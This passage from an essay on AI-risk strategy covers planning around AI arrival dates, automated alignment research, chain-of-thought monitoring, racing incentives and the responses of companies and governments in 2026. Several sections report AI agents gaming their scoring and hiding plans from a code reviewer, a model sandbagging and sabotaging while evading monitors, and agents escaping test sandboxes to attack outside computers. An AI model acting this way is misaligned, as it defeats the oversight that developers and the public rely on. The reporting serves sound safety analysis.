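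Greenblatt's claim that more dangerous worlds offer more leverage is less secure, and he says himself that it depends on his views about risk. Delaney points out that someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should focus on early arrival, because most of the danger is there, while someone who thinks it nearly certain may do better to focus on late arrival, where there is still a good chance of success. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a piece of work raises the odds of survival by a tenth, whatever they were before:

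| Person and arrival date | Chance of catastrophe without the work | Percentage points removed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist, early arrival | 30% | 2.0 |
| Optimist, late arrival | 2% | 0.2 |
| Pessimist, early arrival | 98% | 0.2 |
| Pessimist, late arrival | 60% | 2.3 |

The work does the most good when the odds of a good outcome are closest to even. So the optimist has about ten times as much leverage if AI comes early, and the pessimist has about ten times as much if it comes late. These figures are invented, and the work may not change the odds by the same factor in every scenario. Still, two people who agree on when AI is likely to arrive can reasonably prepare for different dates because they disagree about how dangerous it is.

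Delaney lists other reasons to plan for a late arrival. Many people in the field are young and will have more influence in ten years, and a future American administration may listen to them more than the present one does. He finds the reasons for an early focus slightly stronger, and suggests acting as if AI will arrive on the date by which one thinks its arrival is about 30% likely. On Kokotajlo's March curve, this is around the beginning of 2029. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic, and says that in theory people should weigh the effects of their work across every possible arrival date.

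Another commenter on Ord's essay doubts that the community is well prepared for an early arrival. The community has done plenty of research on problems other than alignment, but the commenter had seen almost no reports on how to solve those problems if AI came soon. If this is right, the people whom Ord suspects of betting on an early arrival have spent much of their effort on work that would be useful only if AI came late.

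### Whether survival is worth more at some dates

MacAskill and Mia Taylor had questioned the argument from leverage two months before Ord's essay, in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They grant that an early arrival is probably riskier and more neglected. But they care about how good the future will be as well as whether humans keep control of it. They therefore value work against an AI takeover by multiplying two quantities:

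reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover.

The second quantity may differ from one arrival date to another. MacAskill and Taylor compare worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each, they estimate the chance of an almost ideal future, assuming that AI does not take over. This requires that no group of fewer than 20 people seizes control, that no other catastrophe ruins civilisation, that enough people with good values hold power, and that society does not then settle on a bad set of values or fail to reconcile different ones. Taylor's probabilities for 2027 give

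0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 ≈ 0.21.

Their results are:

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor therefore values survival 1.29 times as much in the 2035 world as in the 2027 world, and MacAskill 1.54 times as much. Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world should concentrate on 2027 only if they could lower it by more than about 1.3 or 1.5 points there. The advantage of 2035 over 2045 is larger, at 1.93 for Taylor and 1.58 for MacAskill. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, so her ratio should be about 1.75.)

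The 2027 world scores badly mainly because very fast progress could let a few people seize power. The 2045 world does too, mainly because MacAskill and Taylor think China is more likely to lead by then, and that a Chinese lead is more likely to end in extreme concentration of power. These are political guesses, and they had first expected the future to look better the later AI arrived. They say they could easily have ranked 2027 highest if they had made the estimates on another day, and they want readers to take away the multiplication rather than the estimates.

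That is a sensible way to use such rough estimates, but the multiplication matters only to people who value the distant future in this way. Someone who wants to stop 8 billion people from being killed has as much reason to prevent a takeover in 2027 as in 2035.

Even for people who share MacAskill and Taylor's aims, a factor of 1.3 or 1.5 is easily outweighed. If work removes three times as much risk in the 2027 world, focusing on early arrival is still clearly better. MacAskill and Taylor think it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should focus on early dates, because their advantage is large enough there. They are more confident that early arrival is the wrong focus for work on making the future better once people have avoided a takeover. That work is wasted if AI takes over anyway, and they think a takeover is less likely if AI arrives late, so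 they tentatively advise people doing this work to think about 2045. Greenblatt calls this the counterargument he has most sympathy for, though he doesn't currently accept it.

### Adding up the dates

These arguments are all about different parts of one sum. The value of a project is

V = Σ *p*(*t*) × *L*(*t*) × *B*(*t*),

where the sum runs over the periods in which AI might arrive. The probability of arrival in period *t* is *p*(*t*), and *L*(*t*) is the leverage of work if AI arrives then. *B*(*t*) is the project's payoff, meaning how much useful work it will have delivered by that time. Ord's calculation for the book uses only *p* and *B*, with *B* at zero for the first five years. Greenblatt, MacAskill and Taylor are arguing about *L*.

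This example uses Kokotajlo's curve from March, which Ord split into presidential terms, and two invented projects. Project A develops safety tests that a company can use on its next model, and is equally useful whenever AI arrives. Project B founds a research institute that achieves nothing before 2029 and a great deal afterwards.

| AI arrives | Probability | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Leverage, if early work counts for more |
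|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the present term | 28% | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| In the next term | 35% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| In the term after that | 13% | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Later | 24% | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |

If leverage is the same in every period, A is worth 1 and B is worth

0.35 × 2 + 0.13 × 3 + 0.24 × 3 = 1.81.

The institute wins easily, even though there is more than a one in four chance that it comes too late. With the leverage in the last column, A is worth

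0.28 × 4 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.13 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.25 ≈ 1.60,

and B only 1.08. Nearly three quarters of A's value now comes from the present term, when B has nothing to offer. MacAskill and Taylor's adjustment would not reverse this. Dividing the 4 by MacAskill's 1.54 gives a leverage of 2.6, and A still wins by 1.20 to 1.08.

So the choice depends on leverage, which nobody has measured. A post on the blog Multiplier suggests a leverage of 3 before 2029, 1 from 2029 to 2036 and 1/3 after that. These numbers come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and the blogger admits that they may be totally wrong. With them, A scores 1.40 and B scores 1.33, so a modest change in any of the guesses could put B ahead.

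The timeline matters just as much. Ord gives about a 10% chance of arrival before early 2029, and his other figures suggest roughly 18% for each of the next two terms and 54% for later. With those probabilities, B scores higher than A, 1.04 to 0.81, even with a leverage of 4 in the present term. Ord and Kokotajlo could therefore agree about leverage and both projects but choose differently because their timelines differ.

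Kokotajlo's forecast has also moved since Ord divided it up. Soon afterwards, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought his median for AI that can replace a company's programmers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. It also brought forward his median for AI that matches top experts, the event on Ord's chart, by about a year and a half. The AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines again in its next update, and by November Kokotajlo was talking about an intelligence explosion in 2027.

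Suppose half of the probability falls in the present term and the other periods keep their proportions. With equal leverage, B still beats A by 1.26 to 1. But A overtakes B once work is about one and a half times as effective in the present term as in all later ones, compared with almost four times on the March curve.

The same method can help somebody decide whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, a choice the Multiplier post considers. The degree would make each year of work 40% more effective until 2036 and have no effect after that. If AI arrives at the end of 2033, the median date in the example, the student can work for seven years without the degree or for five years at 1.4 times the effect with it, so the two options are equal.

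The blogger then replaces the single date with a distribution over when people will make the most important decisions about AI, many of which may come some years after a technical milestone. Greenblatt, for example, puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in the following four years, 20% in the four after that and 40% later. On these figures, studying for two years would give up the first 15% for a gain of 0.4 × 45%, or 18%, so the degree is slightly better.

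After the blogger multiplies by leverage and rescales the weights to total 100%, 44% of the weight falls before 2029 and 43% between 2029 and 2036. The student would now give up 44% to gain about 17%, and so should go straight to work. This answer changed because of a leverage figure that the blogger doesn't trust, so it shouldn't deter an applicant with an unusually good reason to take the degree. But someone planning to enrol only because it seemed the safe choice should reconsider.

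### One person's work and a funder's money

The sum differs between people, even if they share a timeline, because the good their work would do at each arrival date differs. Delaney would have people at leading AI companies and in key government jobs focus on very early arrival, since they can act now, and high-school students focus on later dates. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours makes the same contrast between a new graduate and a senior official. He sets out scenarios that run from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and thinks not everyone needs to focus on the earliest.

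Ord told Wiblin that individuals needn't each prepare for every arrival date, as long as the community as a whole does. A person can therefore specialise, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution shouldn't abandon it just because AI might come first. People who imagine years of their work becoming useless overnight feel that they would look like fools, but Ord thinks this fear of regret is a poor guide. By his figures, someone who spends five years writing a book has a one in five chance of finishing too late, and may have chosen well even if that happens.

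Researchers would be wrong, though, to treat their own specialism as a forecast. A researcher who works on next year's models because her skills are useful there has no reason to tell students to do the same. If many people choose the most popular date, nobody will be ready for the others. The town near Ord's volcano needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it also needs to start now on earthworks that could divert the lava if the eruption comes later.

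In a note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor advise funders who want to prevent a takeover to think about dates closer to 2035. They expect people with the right skills to be the bottleneck if AI arrives soon, and a funder would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before then. With more time, funders can pay to train researchers and start organisations. They might also pay for AI systems to do safety research, if progress is slow enough that people can use such systems for a while before superintelligence arrives. Supporting candidates for junior political office, recruiting students and helping to build an AI safety field in China all make more sense if AI arrives later, but some of this work has to begin now to be ready in time.

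A large funder can also back both kinds of project, for the same reason that it might back both a halt and careful building. Suppose that each doubling of the money spent on projects like A adds the same amount of value, that the same is true of projects like B, and that these amounts are in proportion to the scores above. The best split is then in proportion to the scores too. With scores of 1.60 and 1.08, the share for A is

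1.60 / (1.60 + 1.08) ≈ 60%.

With equal leverage, the scores were 1 and 1.81, so A's share would be 36%. On Ord's timeline, with high leverage for early work, it would be 44%. A researcher who has to pick one project would switch from A to B between these cases, but a funder would move at most a quarter of the budget. Funders can therefore disagree considerably about timelines and leverage and still support a similar mix of work.

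The ideal split applies to the whole field's spending, not to each funder's grants. Suppose the field already spends $90 million on projects like A and $10 million on projects like B, and a new donor accepts the scores that favour A. The ideal split is 60% for A and 40% for B, so the donor's first $50 million should all go to B, even though the donor believes A is the better kind of project. The first dollars do about six times as much good in B as they would in A.

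To use this rule, a donor has to know how the field divides its effort now. The Multiplier blogger suspects that the division is about right, while Ord suspects that it favours early dates too much. Ord admits that he can't see all of the field's work, and Delaney suggests that somebody should work out the current division.

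## Whether developers can make AI safe or slow down in time

Planning for the right arrival date helps only if the work can lower the risk by then. Developers might learn to make AI safe quickly enough, or they might slow down to give safety research more time. Events in 2026 provide some evidence about both.

### AI systems that repair other AI systems

Alignment research is slow partly because people have to propose each fix, train a model with it and check whether it worked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do all three steps. They chose ten faults that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes).

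For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agent then looked at the other agents' results and repeated the process, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. The scoring program rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

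A method's score on a benchmark is the share of the gap to perfection that it closes,

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

For each fault, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the results on three to five benchmarks, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero. This makes it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one test. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their fixes did not carry over to other tests.

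With several benchmarks, the agents reduced all ten faults. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They nearly always helped in longer audits too, in which another AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They supplied 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%.

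Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a direct comparison. The humans never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts. Because the scores were noisy, the highest was partly luck. The difference in cost is more impressive, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Starting agents with a human idea made no difference to their results.

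In a more ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is an encouraging sign that each generation of AI could help align the next. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve the early version's score on that same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

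Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed its code. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from the attempts they caught. They add that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that pursued a high score more aggressively might tamper with the evaluation itself.

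The most important limit is that an agent can reduce a fault only if someone can measure it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), explains that much alignment research instead requires judgement, for instance about whether evidence from today's models will apply to a stronger one. People and AI agents may both make the same mistake. The research then looks convincing, and everybody is confident that the next system is safe when it is not, even if no agent sabotages anything.

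The agents could try so many ideas because each took half an hour to test, but Chen and colleagues expect some harder faults to appear only when an AI system works on a task for days. Safety research may therefore advance more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. The researchers also have not tested whether their fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks. The study gives good evidence that AI can speed up the repair of known faults, but little evidence about a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

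### Models that are harder to monitor

Developers can also defend against such a system by reading its reasoning. Current models write out a "chain of thought" while working on a problem, and developers use other AI systems to search it for signs of misbehaviour. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling this method valuable but "fragile".

The method worked less well on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and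 thinks the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it rates Astra as better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the flags came from a monitor that relies on the chain of thought, some of the fall may be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour, and outsiders can't tell how much.

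OpenAI could not count on its next model being better still. In September, Reuters reported that the company had called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The tests worked in this case, since OpenAI found the problem before release and acted on it.

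Tests do not always give such a warning. In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. In its assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic admits that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, and says the biased reasoning behind the incidents is less common in its newer models. It also says the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release.

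According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses "looped transformers", a design that can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Some safety experts were more worried that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. They were not necessarily saying that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

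### Why a company may not hold back

Kokotajlo's worry is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then working at OpenAI, apply the idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They define cooperation as keeping up an acceptable level of work on safety, so companies that cooperate can still compete on everything else.

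Suppose two companies each choose whether to hold back or race. In each pair of invented numbers below, the first is the outcome's value to company A and the second is its value to company B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If A is sure that B will hold back, it gets 10 by holding back and 8 by racing, so it holds back. If A is sure that B will race, it gets 0 by holding back and 4 by racing, so it races. When A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is better if

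10*p* > 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above two thirds. Two companies that would both prefer to be careful will therefore race if each is only 60% sure of the other.

Now suppose that racing against a careful rival is worth 12 instead of 8, perhaps because the winner takes most of the market. A then does better by racing whatever B does. Trust no longer helps, because a company does better by racing even if it is sure its rival will hold back. Both companies race and get 4 each, when they could have had 10 each by holding back. Someone has to change the payoffs, and a penalty of 3 for racing would be enough. Racing against a careful rival would then be worth only 9, and each company would hold back if it were more than 50% sure that the other would too.

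Beliefs about danger change the payoffs too. Suppose winning is worth 12, but the hurried system has a probability *q* of killing everyone, which would make winning worth nothing. A company that is sure of its rival then holds back if

12(1 − *q*) < 10,

so *q* has to be above about 17%. Someone near the concerned group's median of 20% would hold back, while someone near the sceptics' 0.12% would race. (Those estimates cover all AI until 2100, so the comparison is rough.) A single sceptical company can therefore start a race among companies that would all have preferred to be careful.

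Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely. One is greater trust that others will cooperate. The other four are changes in payoffs: a larger benefit when everyone holds back, a smaller loss for a company that holds back alone, a smaller gain for one that races against careful rivals, and a worse result when everyone races. In the table above, making any one of these changes by two points lowers the trust each company needs from 67% to 50%.

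Verification gives honest companies a reason to trust one another and reduces what a company can gain by cheating before the others find out. Companies also deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish a rival that cheats, which usually makes cooperation easier. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a game that companies play only once. If AI systems soon take over much of AI research, a company that cheats might gain a decisive lead before anyone can respond.

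The model leaves out a lot, including that companies can hold back to different degrees and can neglect safety without meaning to. Askell and colleagues also concede that companies that enter a market late often do better than the first one. If that is true of AI, companies have less reason to race. They focus on the more pessimistic case, where being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

### What the companies did

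In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The model explains this change, because a company far ahead loses little by waiting, while one with a rival close behind could lose everything. But if every company follows the same rule, nobody pauses in a close race, when the pressure to neglect safety is strongest.

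OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer, after their agents attacked other organisations. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and says its largest planned training run was delayed until 28 August. In August, OpenAI wrote that many jobs involving Astra would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems, and that it would move safety research first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

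OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, less than two weeks after the incident. Before resuming, OpenAI blocked internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the new flaws this exposed. It announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October.

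Outsiders could check only part of this. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers said they had not verified the fixes.

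These pauses show that a company will stop for a few weeks without any promise from its rivals, which the table might lead readers to doubt. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because both companies had just embarrassed themselves in public and a second attack during the repairs could have harmed them more than the delay did. OpenAI still released Astra six days after restarting its largest run. We can't tell from this whether a company would stop for a year to let safety research catch up.

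### What governments did

On 29 September, about two weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

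The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date. These steps could make it easier for companies to trust one another if the auditors are independent and publish their findings. But the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, and a company that hires its own auditor has some control over who inspects it.

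Experience in other industries suggests that the lack of enforcement matters. Askell and colleagues compare the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the body through which nuclear power companies inspect one another. Most people consider the nuclear scheme more successful, which Askell and colleagues suggest may be because a government regulator can monitor it and impose meaningful penalties. American agencies may yet put some of this pressure on AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several of them, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new government task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days.

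The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They could not agree on a name for the talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, the two presidents agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The American treasury secretary announced this on television, but no written statement mentioned it. The same week, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

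The European Union, by contrast, has a binding law on AI, the AI Act. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent companies its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

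Even so, the Commission has struggled to find out what happened. Companies must report serious incidents to it, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she told journalists that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The AI Office had therefore asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

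Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information. The law exempts research activities, so the companies may argue that it doesn't cover incidents during testing. The Commission could instead treat those incidents as failures to assess risk.

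| Measure | Voluntary? | Verified by outsiders? | Lasting? | Costly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's unconditional pause pledge | Yes | No | No, dropped in February 2026 | Potentially very |
| OpenAI's pauses | Yes | In small part | No, days or weeks | Somewhat, through delayed training |
| Anthropic's pauses | Yes | Not publicly | No, several weeks | Somewhat |
| White House accord | Yes | Not yet, auditors due by the end of 2026 | Too early to say | Little so far |
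| US-China dialogue | Yes, for both governments | No | Too early to say | Hardly at all |
| EU enforcement powers | No | The Commission can inspect, but has so far asked questions | Yes, unless the law changes | Potentially, but no fines yet |

Every voluntary measure that companies have carried out was brief or required fairly little sacrifice. Under competitive pressure, Anthropic dropped the pledge that could have required its largest sacrifice, as one would expect from the table of payoffs.

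### What would count against each strategy

People who want companies to build carefully can take some encouragement from 2026. AI agents repaired known faults cheaply, OpenAI's tests stopped a bad model before release, and two leading companies paused their work though no law required it. Those who hold this view can see the incidents as the survivable warnings that Amodei hopes developers will learn from.

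Three observations would count against them. The first would be that automated fixes wear off when companies train a model further, or fail on agents that work for days. The second would be another serious attack by a model that had passed the tests companies added after the previous attack. Anthropic's failure to detect the problem in 2026 already counts against them somewhat, and a repeat would count much more because the company would have known what to look for. The third would be that companies keep releasing models as the models' reasoning becomes harder to monitor, without finding another method that works at least as well.

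Supporters of a halt see the same year's events as proof that promises don't hold. A pledge was dropped when rivals came close, the pauses ended before outsiders had checked the fixes, and no government has limited how capable a model may be. They can also argue that the automated study covered the easy part of the problem, since nobody can measure the faults they fear most.

Their view should be open to evidence too. Researchers could hide dangerous behaviour in a model and ask automated researchers to find and remove it without telling them what it was. If the automated researchers succeeded on several generations of increasingly capable models, and outside testers confirmed it, the claim that careful building can't work would be much weaker. Yudkowsky could answer that a superintelligence would still defeat the automated researchers. But if no result from weaker systems could change his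 mind, he can't treat bad results from them as evidence for his view.

A halt also has to be workable. If the United States and China cannot even maintain a channel for reporting incidents, they are unlikely to let each other inspect their data centres. Virkkunen's difficulties are also a bad sign, because a regulator that learns about incidents from newspapers may not notice a secret training run. Supporters of a treaty can reply that its inspectors would mainly count chips. Governments could test how well that works now by having inspectors try to find every large cluster of chips in a cooperating country, then comparing their list with the real one.

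## What disagreement has done to the AI-risk community

People who want to halt AI development and people who want to build AI carefully have argued for years without changing many minds. Some people on both sides have still signed the same public statements, which give some idea of what the AI-risk community can jointly support.

### Three statements

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, which says that people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a short statement might help. The organisers did not ask for any particular policy, so both the people running AI companies and people who wanted those companies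 closed could sign.

The Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause in 2023, launched the second statement in October 2025. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers would do it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. They included Prince Harry and the American nationalist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety later reported more than 50,000 signatories.

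The third, "Pacing the Frontier", came from employees of the AI companies, 1,134 of whom had signed it by 28 July 2026 (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

| | Extinction statement, 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Pacing the Frontier, 2026 |
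|---|---|---|---|
| What the signatories wanted | For the world to treat the risk as a priority | A ban until two conditions hold | American support for an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down |
| What would have to stop at once | Nothing | Work on superintelligence | Nothing |
| Best-known company heads who signed | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei | None from a leading US company, by Max Tegmark's account | Dario Amodei |

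Company leaders signed a general warning about extinction from AI, did not sign a call for a ban, and later signed a request that governments prepare the means to slow AI development. Some prominent scientists outside the companies signed both the warning and the call for a ban. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, as signatories of the warning, and both signed the call for a ban in 2025. The community therefore seems able to agree that extinction is a serious risk, and its members inside the companies can agree that governments should be able to slow AI development.

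They do not agree on whether governments should use that power. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the employees' letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, with comments from signers. Vie McCoy of OpenAI opposes stopping and promises to fight any permanent pause. McCoy's colleague Leo Gao thinks the world is in a deadly race and must slow down to survive. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause, which is presumably why both could sign it.

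Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter progress but went through it clause by clause and found most of it too soft. He complained, for example, that the vague phrase "emerging risks" could mean today's hacking incidents or the replacement of humanity. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also prefers that wording but thinks the word "stop" would have lost many signatures.

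Signatures are also an imperfect measure of support. By the evening of the launch, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to rough figures that Mowshowitz quotes. Many of the rest may not have seen it yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

People who refuse to sign may object to only part of a statement. One reader of Tegmark's post about the 2025 statement had signed in 2023, and would happily have signed again if the only condition had been scientific agreement about safety. This reader objected to requiring public support, because the public had opposed seat belts and the smallpox vaccine. Another, who appeared to work at OpenAI, thought nobody could define superintelligence well enough to ban it, and feared that a ban would drive development into secrecy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell signed, but denied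 that the proposal was a ban "in the usual sense". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him describing it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

By the autumn of 2026 some people wanted more than general support for pacing. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed calls for pacing in *Statement* (2026) but said the situation required practical solutions. In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, asked for specific measures. iXBT's *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026) reports that they want developers to cut models off from outside networks during tests, independent bodies to supervise those tests, and a register of serious security incidents. Yann LeCun did not sign, and called the recent incidents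 engineering failures. Someone who shares that view can still want all three measures, since engineers also keep registers of failures.

### Tegmark's two camps

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, thinks the 2025 statement revealed a split that the 2023 one had hidden. He describes it in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025). Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", arguing that somebody will build it anyway, so a careful company or country should get there first. Camp B says nobody should race, because superintelligence could escape control, destroy freedom or kill everyone. Tegmark says he personally invited the head of every leading American AI company to sign the 2025 statement, and none did.

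He adds that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments. Camp B tends to want binding standards like those for medicines, which companies cannot sell until independent experts approve them. He doesn't claim that people's employers determine their camp. Somebody at a leading company told him he would have signed if he had not feared for his career.

Readers criticized the division for several reasons. One thought it described a real difference but worried that naming the camps would harden them, especially when the title is a call to pick a side. That reader also noted that Camp B includes both people who would never build superintelligence and people who would wait until it was safe. Others replied that these two groups can settle their difference later, because both want the race to stop now.

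Another reader proposed a third group, who don't know whether alignment or a halt is more likely to succeed and want both to have enough resources. A critic called this group "fake" and guessed that almost nobody who claims to belong to it behaves accordingly. Nobody in the argument offered a count. At least one person plausibly belongs to the group, the Bayesian Investor blogger, who strongly supports MIRI's off-switch but places most hope in strategies that need no halt.

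The label "race" also misdescribes why some people are in Camp A. One reader who leaned that way said that Yudkowsky's treaty seemed politically hopeless while Russia was at war in Europe and China was threatening Taiwan, and that developers could learn from systems short of superintelligence. Someone with these views may regret the race and still think that building carefully is the best option left. Tegmark's longer description allows for this position because it includes the belief that superintelligence is inevitable.

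A defender of the division also disliked polarisation, but said people needed to hear that one camp's plan would kill everyone and the other's would not. That is a good reason to be blunt if the defender is right about the danger, but it won't persuade anyone who isn't already convinced.

The camps have since become harder to tell apart. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the people building AI increasingly think they may have to slow down, but that doing so alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. Amodei, who did not sign in 2025, has since proposed legal limits on how fast AI takes over its own development. His position on binding rules now resembles Camp B's, but he still opposes a halt.

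### What 17 experts said

Tegmark's camps also leave out much of what people in the field disagree about. Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about what would happen, what to do and what mistakes the field had made. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), he reports more opposition to the standard views than he had expected.

| View | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
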